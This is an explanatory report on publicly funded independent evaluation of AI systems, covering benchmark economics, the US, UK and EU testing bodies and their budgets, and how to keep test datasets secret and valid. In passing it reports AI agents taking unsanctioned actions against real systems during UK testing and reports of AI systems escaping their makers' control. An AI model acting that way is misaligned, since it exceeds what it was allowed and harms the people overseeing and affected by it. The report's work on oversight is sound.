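# Government-funded independent evaluation of AI systems

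## What is independent evaluation of AI, and why might it need public money?

An evaluation of an AI system is an empirical test of what the system can do, how well, or what harm it can cause. An evaluation is independent when neither the system's developer nor whoever supplies the resources controls its design, conduct and publication. Several governments now run or pay for such tests. The usual argument for spending public money on them is economic. Many people benefit from a trustworthy test without paying for it, so private firms supply too few.

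Suppose a hospital wants software that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays, and a vendor reports that its product finds 95 per cent of cases. The hospital would like to know which patients the vendor tested it on, whether it works as well for very old patients or with a different scanner, and whether patients fare better when doctors use it. To answer these questions, the hospital needs X-rays that the vendor has never had, with confirmed diagnoses, as well as staff who can run the comparison and a contract that lets it publish the result. Many hospitals do less than this. University of Minnesota researchers analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 US hospitals and found that about 65 per cent used predictive models, mostly to forecast how inpatients would fare. The researchers also found that 61 per cent of hospitals checked their models for accuracy and 44 per cent checked them for bias, and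 that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to check at all. A hospital that does run the test pays for results that hundreds of other hospitals could use.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and independence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and a rule for counting missed cases and false alarms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as the standardised data, tasks and metrics that let people compare models with one another and over time.

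Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. A benchmark would measure the X-ray software's average performance, while a red team would look for X-rays that fool it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Commerce Department, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the entry, red teams often work with developers, so red-teaming need not be independent.

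Evaluators combine these methods. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its approach after its first year in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It used automatically graded questions, multi-step tasks in which a model uses software tools, probing by subject experts, and experiments comparing people who had AI help with people who had only existing tools such as internet search. It expected the automated tests to take a few days and the most thorough expert work to take several weeks. It also thought the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

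An evaluator's independence depends on more than being outside the company whose AI it tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) divides independence into questions about control: who defines the harms, tasks and scoring; who holds the computing, data, funding and model access; and whether a participant can publish, repeat and continue the work. A government can take part in a test without controlling it. In one joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the tests ran on the lead participant's platform and Kenya did not set the scoring.

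### Who evaluates now

Developers test their own systems and usually publish some results at release. Buyers and officials commonly rely on those results, since running the tests again costs money. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 of these release-time reports with 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties, on seven social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously, though part of the difference in rigour may arise because the search for third-party papers kept only peer-reviewed ones. Only developers, however, can report with authority where training data came from or what a model cost to build.

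Some developers invite outside firms and nonprofits to test models, often before release. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do unaided, has a page titled *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that lists its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) as partnerships with the developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) objects that the company sets the terms whether it only grants access or also pays for the evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators with employee-like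 access, and tensions soon arose over what those evaluators may publish.

Academic groups build many of the public benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HELM, a Stanford project that scores language models on many measures.

Public bodies have been evaluating AI for longer than the recent attention to it suggests. NIST began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems. In a pilot reported by NIST (2025), staff combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing, and compared the judgements of expert annotators with the impressions of ordinary testers. Nine countries and the European Union now work together on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice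 Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

Government rules on AI mostly leave evaluation to the organizations being evaluated. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laws, bills, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some provisions counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

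Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, though in their abstract Schwab and colleagues recognise only the EU's. Even the EU does not require an outside tester. These figures count provisions, so a voluntary guideline counts as much as a statute, and a jurisdiction that writes many documents counts more than one that writes few. They are evidence of what governments ask for, but poor evidence of how much testing takes place. Illinois, which is outside the sample, has gone further. Kalkar and colleagues report that a July 2026 law there will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

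### The public-good argument

Esposito and Zhang (2026) make the economic argument most explicitly in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A benchmark that serves as a public standard is a public good in the technical sense, because one person's use of a score does not reduce its availability to others, and the producer cannot stop people who have not paid from using it.

Their model starts from the fact that nobody observes a system's true quality, *q*. People observe a score, *s*:

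*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *ξ* is systematic bias, such as the boost a system gets from training on the test questions, and *ε* is random noise. *B* is the benchmark's validity, meaning its power to tell systems apart. Because *B* divides the noise, doubling *B* cuts the noise's variance to a quarter.

Validity costs money. Somebody has to recruit experts, write hard questions, check for leaks and replace questions as systems outgrow them. Let *I* stand for this investment, *C*(*I*) for its cost and *V*(*B*) for the benefit to everyone who relies on the scores, including regulators, researchers and buyers such as the hospital. Society as a whole does best by investing until the next unit brings in exactly what it costs:

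*V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*)

A private producer makes the same calculation with a smaller benefit. It captures only a share of the social value, which Esposito and Zhang call *α*, a number between 0 and 1:

*αV*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*)

A producer with *α* below 1 will underinvest if each further unit of investment yields less than the one before and costs at least as much.

Esposito and Zhang give no numbers for this part of the model, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose the benefit to society is 20 times the square root of spending. The next unit of spending then yields 10 divided by that square root, which falls to its cost of 1 when spending reaches 100. Society gains 200 from spending 100, a net benefit of 100. Now let *α* be 0.1, so that the producer receives only 2 times the square root of spending. Its next unit earns 1 divided by the square root, so it stops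 at a spending of 1. Society gains 20 from that spending, a net benefit of 19. Stopping at 1 is still the producer's best choice, since spending 100 would have earned it only 20.

The hundredfold gap depends heavily on the choice of curve. Under this curve, private spending is 100 times the square of *α*, so a producer that captured half the value would spend 25, and one that captured nine tenths would spend 81. If the benefit were instead 100 times the natural logarithm of spending, the optimum would still be 100, but a producer with *α* at 0.1 would spend 10. Any *α* below 1 produces a shortfall, but its size depends on facts that the model doesn't include.

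An evaluator can try to capture more of the value of its tests by keeping the questions secret and charging for each test. It can then exclude those who don't pay from the test, even if it can't exclude them from the published score. But the obvious customers are developers, who want good scores. Dave and colleagues observe that evaluators are typically not paid in proportion to the value others get from their measurements. They simulate a business in which the evaluator sells extra submissions and early access to the companies it scores. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit ratings as a real precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that missed the top rating at one agency could go to another. Esposito and Zhang add that a developer gains from steering a benchmark towards tasks it is good at, and gains more when more depends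 on the score. They expect private markets to produce too few impartial tests and too many flattering ones.

### Objections and replies

Money for tests already exists. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) repeats reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark. Developers have commercial reasons to find faults before their customers do. Foundations can fund outside evaluators, and academics publish tests for knowledge or reputation, motives the model leaves out. Suppose such donors bring spending in the worked example up to 25 units. The net benefit is then already 75 out of a possible 100, and the most public money could add falls from 81 to 25. If donors also withdrew one unit for every unit the government put in, the first 25 units of public money would not increase total spending. A larger grant would still increase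 it, but taxpayers would be replacing money that donors had given voluntarily.

This objection is a stronger argument against the claimed size of the shortfall than against its existence, because much private spending buys something other than a valid public test. Computing bought to climb a leaderboard improves the score without improving the benchmark. Internal tests help the developer, but outsiders can't check or reuse them unless the developer publishes the details. Esposito and Zhang similarly argue that firms buying AI systems each set up their own human review, at great total cost, and that little of what one firm learns reaches the next.

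The model cannot be used to estimate how far public money would displace donations, because it includes one private producer and no donors. Displacement should be smallest where private funders cannot do the work at all. One such area, according to UK AISI, is testing that draws on a state's own national security information.

Another objection is that even if voluntary payment falls short, taxpayers need not make up the difference. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fee on AI companies, paid into a common fund whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Companies already finance the oversight of US auditors and much of US drug review through compulsory fees. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in money flowing to evaluators, but their reasoning holds regardless of that interest. The public-good argument supports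 collective payment, and a levy would provide that as well as a tax would, provided that a legislature made the levy compulsory and the companies had no say in who tests them.

Governments may also spend the money badly. The model compares a private producer with a planner who, unlike any real ministry, knows the value of every test and invests exactly the right amount. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly evaluate themselves, but that regulators rarely know the subject well enough to design good criteria. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests that publicly funded tests need not be written by government staff alone. A public institute can write its own tests, which helps with secrecy and independence but costs a lot and does little for outside evaluators. It can hire contractors to work alongside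 its staff, which takes more coordination. Or it can make grants to outside groups, which leaves room for experiment but weakens quality control.

The most important unknown is *α*. Esposito and Zhang assume that it is below 1 and list its actual value as a question for later research. Their data cover the pay of more than a thousand professionals who do evaluation and training work through micro1, a company that supplies such experts. People on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than people on the easiest quarter. This is fair evidence that skilled evaluators are scarce, though it comes from a firm with a commercial stake in that scarcity, and it doesn't measure *α*. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect too little investment in shared, credible tests, but no basis for any particular budget.

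The model also represents everything an evaluator needs as one sum of money, but a public evaluator needs four different inputs: test data that developers have not seen, computing power and access to the systems themselves, outsiders who look for flaws its own tests miss, and trained staff to design the work and interpret the results. A budget can pay for the data, computing power, outside testers and staff, though experts take years to train. Access to an unreleased model depends instead on the developer's consent or on a law that compels it.

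## Which governments test AI systems now, and with what mandates and budgets?

Most public bodies that test advanced AI can do so only with the developer's consent. The United States and the United Kingdom each run a specialist testing centre inside government, but neither can compel a company to hand over a model. The European Union has given that power to its AI Office. The British centre's annual budget is about nine times the American centre's, although American companies build many of the most capable models.

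### The US testing centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre assesses the safety of new AI systems, but it has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials say it now reports informally to the White House. The head of NIST is filling in as director, after one director lasted only days in April 2026 and the next resigned after a few months.

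No statute establishes CAISSI, so an administration can rename it or change its priorities without asking Congress. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

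Developers have given NIST access to their models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to provide access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and that some frontier developers had not signed one. One bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation before deployment for certain models.

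Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, so the centre may have received less. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, or $120 million in all. An authorisation sets how much Congress may give a programme, and a separate appropriation supplies the money, usually a year at a time. The bill could therefore become law without increasing the centre's budget.

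Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, arguing that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He later withdrew it, along with an amendment to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill's later progress. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs. Roll Call reports no costing behind either figure, so both are weak evidence of what testing costs. OpenAI, whose systems the centre would test, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

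Obernolte is drafting a wider AI bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would give the centre a statutory basis, add frontier safety provisions and pre-empt many state AI laws. If the pre-emption covered the Illinois audit law, the bill would strengthen the federal tester but remove a state requirement for independent audits.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, before the Senate had settled the year's spending. On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft awaiting markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill. The opening summary of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies, but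 does not single out CAISSI. The bill recommends $81.06 billion in total, of which $20 million for the centre would be about one four-thousandth.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created another way for the US government to test models and gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency. The order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks measure advanced cyber capabilities, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems. A model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".

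A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development meets that description. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The Congressional Research Service takes these partners to include companies that run critical infrastructure.

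The order sets no separate period before public release, which might come weeks after release to the partners or very soon after it. It also does not guarantee the full 30 days. UK AISI estimated early on that its most thorough work takes several weeks, which suggests that a month is enough for a serious examination but leaves little time to fix a flaw and test again.

The director of the NSA makes the key determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and other defence officials. NIST, the government's measurement agency, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult on the determination. NIST therefore has less say than the NSA over the most consequential test.

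Because the benchmarks are classified, developers cannot train models on the questions, but most outsiders also cannot check whether the questions are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who gain early access to the most advanced models.

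The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with the government still making the final decision. It accepts that this would take extra time and money, but argues that both are manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The proposal would therefore add technical scrutiny without making the assessment independent of the department that controls it.

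Companies do not have to take part. The order expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

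The administration has other means of pressure, however. According to the same analysis, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may reasonably consider this when deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme, so participation could be high even without a legal duty. Such participation would be an unreliable basis for testing, because it would depend on each administration's choices and on how companies interpreted its intentions.

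*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who said that the government had finished the framework by its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

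Trump's order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would receive. It also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for another of the order's projects, a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes.

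The order's narrow subject matters as much as its funding. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, meaning the alignment of systems with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Officials can learn something important about a frontier model from a classified test of its hacking ability, but a hospital could not use that test to find out whether its X-ray software misses pneumonia in very old patients.

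### The United Kingdom

UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute is a research body within central government. It started in the science department and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, according to its official profile.

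UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who evaluate risks to national security and public safety and research safeguards and ways to keep AI systems under control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Testing can itself be hazardous. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

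The AI Security Institute doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It has compared them with closed models and found that, on cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that could test only open models would therefore still learn a good deal about what frontier models could do half a year before, but too late to influence the release of a dangerous closed model.

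The institute has no legal power to make companies share anything, so it can test unreleased closed models only if they agree. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to models before release has been under threat. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop a system. An institute with only a right to test could find a serious danger and still be unable to delay the release.

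The government had already moved towards compulsory testing in mid-October, when it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause changes nothing for the institute until Parliament passes it. Even then, the government would have to enforce it against companies whose offices, staff and computers are mostly abroad. A developer might cooperate to avoid losing British customers, but it could also release its model later in Britain than elsewhere.

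In a speech that month, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends cabinet, also promised the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards and said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The institute coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has cooperation agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts, according to a written answer to Parliament (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

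The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, evidently not counted in that figure. The government's 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million within a £2 billion package for AI. According to Highways Magazine, the package covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, which would make the institute's share £60 million a year. But the review set day-to-day departmental budgets for only the first three of those years. If the whole sum fell within them, the average would be £80 million a year.

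In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on standards, and the Budget four days later included it. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, although in the same announcement it promised £10 million "per year" for work on how AI will change jobs.

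### The European Union and other governments

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, legal powers that the British and American centres lack. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not settle whether it is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf. Under the Act's original timetable, from August 2026 the Commission could fine a developer that refused access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

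These powers allow the office to investigate but do not require it to test each new model before release. Developers of models with systemic risk must carry out their own evaluations. The powers may still improve those evaluations, since developers have more reason to be careful if they expect a regulator to check their results.

The Commission may not use its powers firmly. Schwab and colleagues discuss the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the EU has repeatedly delayed putting the Act into effect. They also discuss why an evaluation in Brussels could matter elsewhere. A developer can sell the same trained model in every market and change only the documents that go with it. If it does, a flaw that European evaluators find is probably also in the version that Canadians or Indians use, and publishing the finding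 would help their governments too.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up organisations similar to UK AISI. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada opened theirs in 2024, and India announced one in January 2025. Governments tended to put the new institutes in research or technology bodies. Japan chose its Information-technology Promotion Agency, South Korea a state-funded electronics laboratory, and Singapore a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

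That choice fits what Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Governments had built the capacity to observe general-purpose models, but almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

A weak mandate may be realistic for these governments, which must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. An institute without legal powers can still test the models the country's citizens already use, check them in local languages, and advise ministries on what to buy. It can also share methods and results with other countries through the international network. To test unreleased models, though, each institute has to negotiate with the developer, and a small country has less to offer in exchange than a large market does.

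### Comparing the budgets

*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) values the additional £120 million at $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, UK AISI's £66 million a year is worth about $89 million, nearly nine times CAISI's maximum. ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which would match the £60 million average from the spending review.

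How much the additional £120 million would widen the gap depends on the period it covers, which is unknown. It therefore can't be compared directly with the American $10 million, which is for a single year. If the government spread the £120 million evenly over four years, UK AISI would have about £96 million ($129 million) a year. Over three years, the annual total would be about $142 million, and if the institute received everything in one year, that year's total would be about $250 million. CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget would be at most about one-thirteenth of the lowest total and one twenty-fifth of the highest.

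Even the annual figures cover different work. UK AISI's budget funds research on safeguards and control as well as evaluation. CAISSI's $10 million excludes what the NSA and other agencies spend on classified tests under Executive Order 14409, so total American spending on evaluation is higher by an unknown amount.

The British Budget also funds several related projects excluded from this comparison. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both deal with threats to systems already in use, whereas UK AISI's evaluations examine the models themselves.

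The table converts the American and British figures at the October 2026 rate.

| Funding | Sum as stated | US dollars a year | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | A ceiling; leaves out classified testing by other agencies |
| CAISSI, House committee bill | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Proposed authorisation, which would not itself supply money |
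| CAISSI, Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | $100 million | Withdrawn |
| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | No separate sum | Unknown | Comes from existing agency budgets |
| UK AISI, base budget | £66 million a year | $89 million | Pays for research as well as evaluation; leaves out the public computing programmes |
| UK AISI, 2025 spending review | £240 million over three or four years | $80 million to $107 million | Probably overlaps with the base budget, so the two should not be added |
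| UK AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million, no period stated | Unknown | Total of $161 million; not an annual figure |

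## How do public test datasets stay secret, hard and valid?

A public evaluator that buys a good test has to keep spending on it, because tests become less useful over time. One cause is contamination, when test items or close copies of them appear in a system's training data, so the system can score well from memory. The other is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

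Test questions can contaminate training data without anyone being dishonest, because developers train models on large parts of the internet and people copy published questions onto web pages and into code repositories. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another that found that score inflation grows with both the amount of leaked data and model size. If the second result holds generally, leaks raise the scores of large models more than those of small ones, which distorts rankings as well as scores.

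Keeping a test secret does not prevent saturation. Esposito and Zhang give the example of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models exceeded human performance within eighteen months. A secret version would have stayed hard for longer only to the extent that leaks had caused the high scores.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop selective reporting either. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, and then published the top scorer. If all 27 were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent and normally distributed, the best score would still be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value. Publishing every result would correct this bias.

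### How a test depreciates

Esposito and Zhang build a benchmark's validity, the *B* of their underinvestment model, from the separate items in the test:

*B* = Σ *ω* × *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is an item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best current models on the same scale, and *ω* is the item's weight. The exposure *z* runs from 0 for a fully secret item to 1 for one that developers or their models can fully predict. It covers both leaks and developers' tuning of systems to a test's format or scoring rule. The function *φ* is highest when *θ* equals *c* and decreases as *θ* moves above or below *c*, because every leading model gets very easy items right and very hard items wrong.

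Esposito and Zhang leave the exact shape of *φ* open. For illustration, it could be the bell curve exp(−*x*²/2), where *x* is *θ* − *c*. A fresh, secret item at the frontier then scores exp(0), or 1. After the frontier has moved two units, the same item scores exp(−2), or 0.135, if it is still secret, and 0.068 if it is half exposed. Since the random noise in a published score is divided by *B*, a test made up entirely of these half-exposed items would have almost fifteen times as much random error as it had when new.

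An evaluator can slow the decline by writing some items ahead of the frontier. For example, if five equally weighted secret items all start at the frontier, their average score is 1 today, 0.135 after the frontier has moved two units, and almost zero after four. If their difficulties are spread evenly from the frontier to four units above it, the average is 0.35 today, rises to 0.50 after two units, and returns to 0.35 after four. The spread-out test is less precise at first but stays useful for longer, and it costs more at the start because harder items cost more.

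Replacing a test gets more expensive as AI systems improve, because harder items cost more to write. Let *C*(*θ*) be the least an evaluator can spend to produce an item of difficulty *θ*. Esposito and Zhang assume that *C* rises increasingly steeply with difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest questions. A useful replacement item has to be near the frontier of AI capability, *c*, so it costs about *C*(*c*), which rises as *c* advances. If, for illustration, an item cost $100 times the square of its difficulty, it would cost $400 at difficulty 2, $1,600 at 4 and $3,600 at 6. Replacing a thousand-item test each time the frontier reached one of those levels would cost $400,000, then $1.6 million, then $3.6 million. Faster AI progress would also make replacements more frequent.

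The steepening rise in cost is an assumption, and it fits questions that somebody has to invent better than questions answered by measurement. If a later biopsy settles what an X-ray showed, for example, a harder case doesn't require a cleverer question writer. A public body that can obtain such data may avoid part of the rising cost.

The evaluator also needs to know which test items have become too easy. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimate the difficulty of individual items with generalised linear mixed models, a family of regression methods, which also separate the sources of variation in the results. An evaluator could use such estimates to retire items that every leading model now gets right.

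### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST opened a programme of hidden tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme separately from CAISSI. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), an outside organisation, called a data provider, gives NIST an original dataset that others cannot obtain and a meaningful task to go with it. In return, the provider learns how leading models do on its data without running the evaluation itself. In the early phases, NIST will choose tests by how easily they would fit into the system and how much they would matter.

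Under NIST's *FAQs*, developers may then voluntarily submit any model that works with its programming interface and meets its criteria. NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows. The tests take place in a "sequestered testbed environment", which Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes as isolated. NIST promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. However, the road map lists security sufficient for operational data in that category as a goal for the finished programme. The FAQs also leave open whether a company may keep a closed model on its own servers during a test.

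For each item, NIST gives the model a prompt, compares the answer with a reference label and computes a score. It estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the score on many random resamples of the items. Developers and the public see the names of the model, dataset and task, the measure used, the score and its margin of error. The website will carry results for all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, so a developer that entered 27 variants could not publish only the best. The overview also says that summary reports will appear at least once a year.

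AITE began with three tests and the results of one open example model, released in autumn 2025. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores in the table. The last column shows what a system would score without looking at the images.

| Test | Hidden items | The model's task | Measure (0 is perfect) | Example model | Blind answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | 641 images | Give the probabilities of no dot, a single dot and a double dot | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.22 at most |
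| Genomics | 10,000 images | Decide whether all the listed genetic variants are correct | Average of two error rates | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Decide whether a public safety event is taking place | Weighted misses and false alarms | 0.069 | 1, if normalised |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Engineers tune them by adjusting voltages, and the images in the first test show how a device responds. According to NIST's plan for the quantum test (2026), an algorithm based on established physics produced the reference labels and four experts independently checked them. A system that gave each of the three states a probability of one third would have an error of at most 0.22, and the example model's error was higher.

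In the genomics test, a model sees an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of places where the DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome. According to NIST's plan for the genomics test (2026), the images come from difficult regions of the genome, and the labels are based on an accurate assembly from several sequencing technologies, which experts confirmed. The example model again did worse than a coin toss, which would average an error rate of 0.5. On both tests, the shortfall is larger than NIST's stated margin of error. The tests therefore aren't saturated for this model, but one model's results can't show whether the items are near the limit of what current models can do or far beyond it. NIST intends to add harder tasks as models improve.

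The public safety score is harder to read. NIST's plan for the public safety test (2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a miss, since a dispatcher must review every alarm, and assumes that real events make up 1 per cent of cases. These choices combine into a final measure:

normalised cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

In a test of 3,000 cases, one false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the normalised score. A normalised score of 0.069 would therefore mean that the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7 per cent of the events. But the results page calls the figure only a "Detection Cost Function Value", and the plan also includes an unnormalised cost. On that scale, always answering "no" scores 0.01, so 0.069 would be almost seven times worse. NIST could make clear which score it reported by posting the miss and false-alarm rates separately. A city that feared missed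 emergencies more than false alarms could then apply its own weights.

Secret and difficult test items may still be poor evidence of how a system performs in real use. The safety videos are scripted and mostly filmed at a distance, so a dispatcher would also want results from unscripted footage. In the FAQs for its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, but suggests that some generalisation may become possible once AITE has many datasets. AITE aims for hundreds of tests, and NIST gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period.

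### The two-way secrecy problem

NIST can easily keep test questions secret from the developer of an open model by running the model where the questions are stored. Testing a closed model puts either the questions or the model at risk. If the evaluator sends its questions to the company's servers, the company can read and record them. If the company puts the model on government machines, someone could copy a product that cost a great deal to build.

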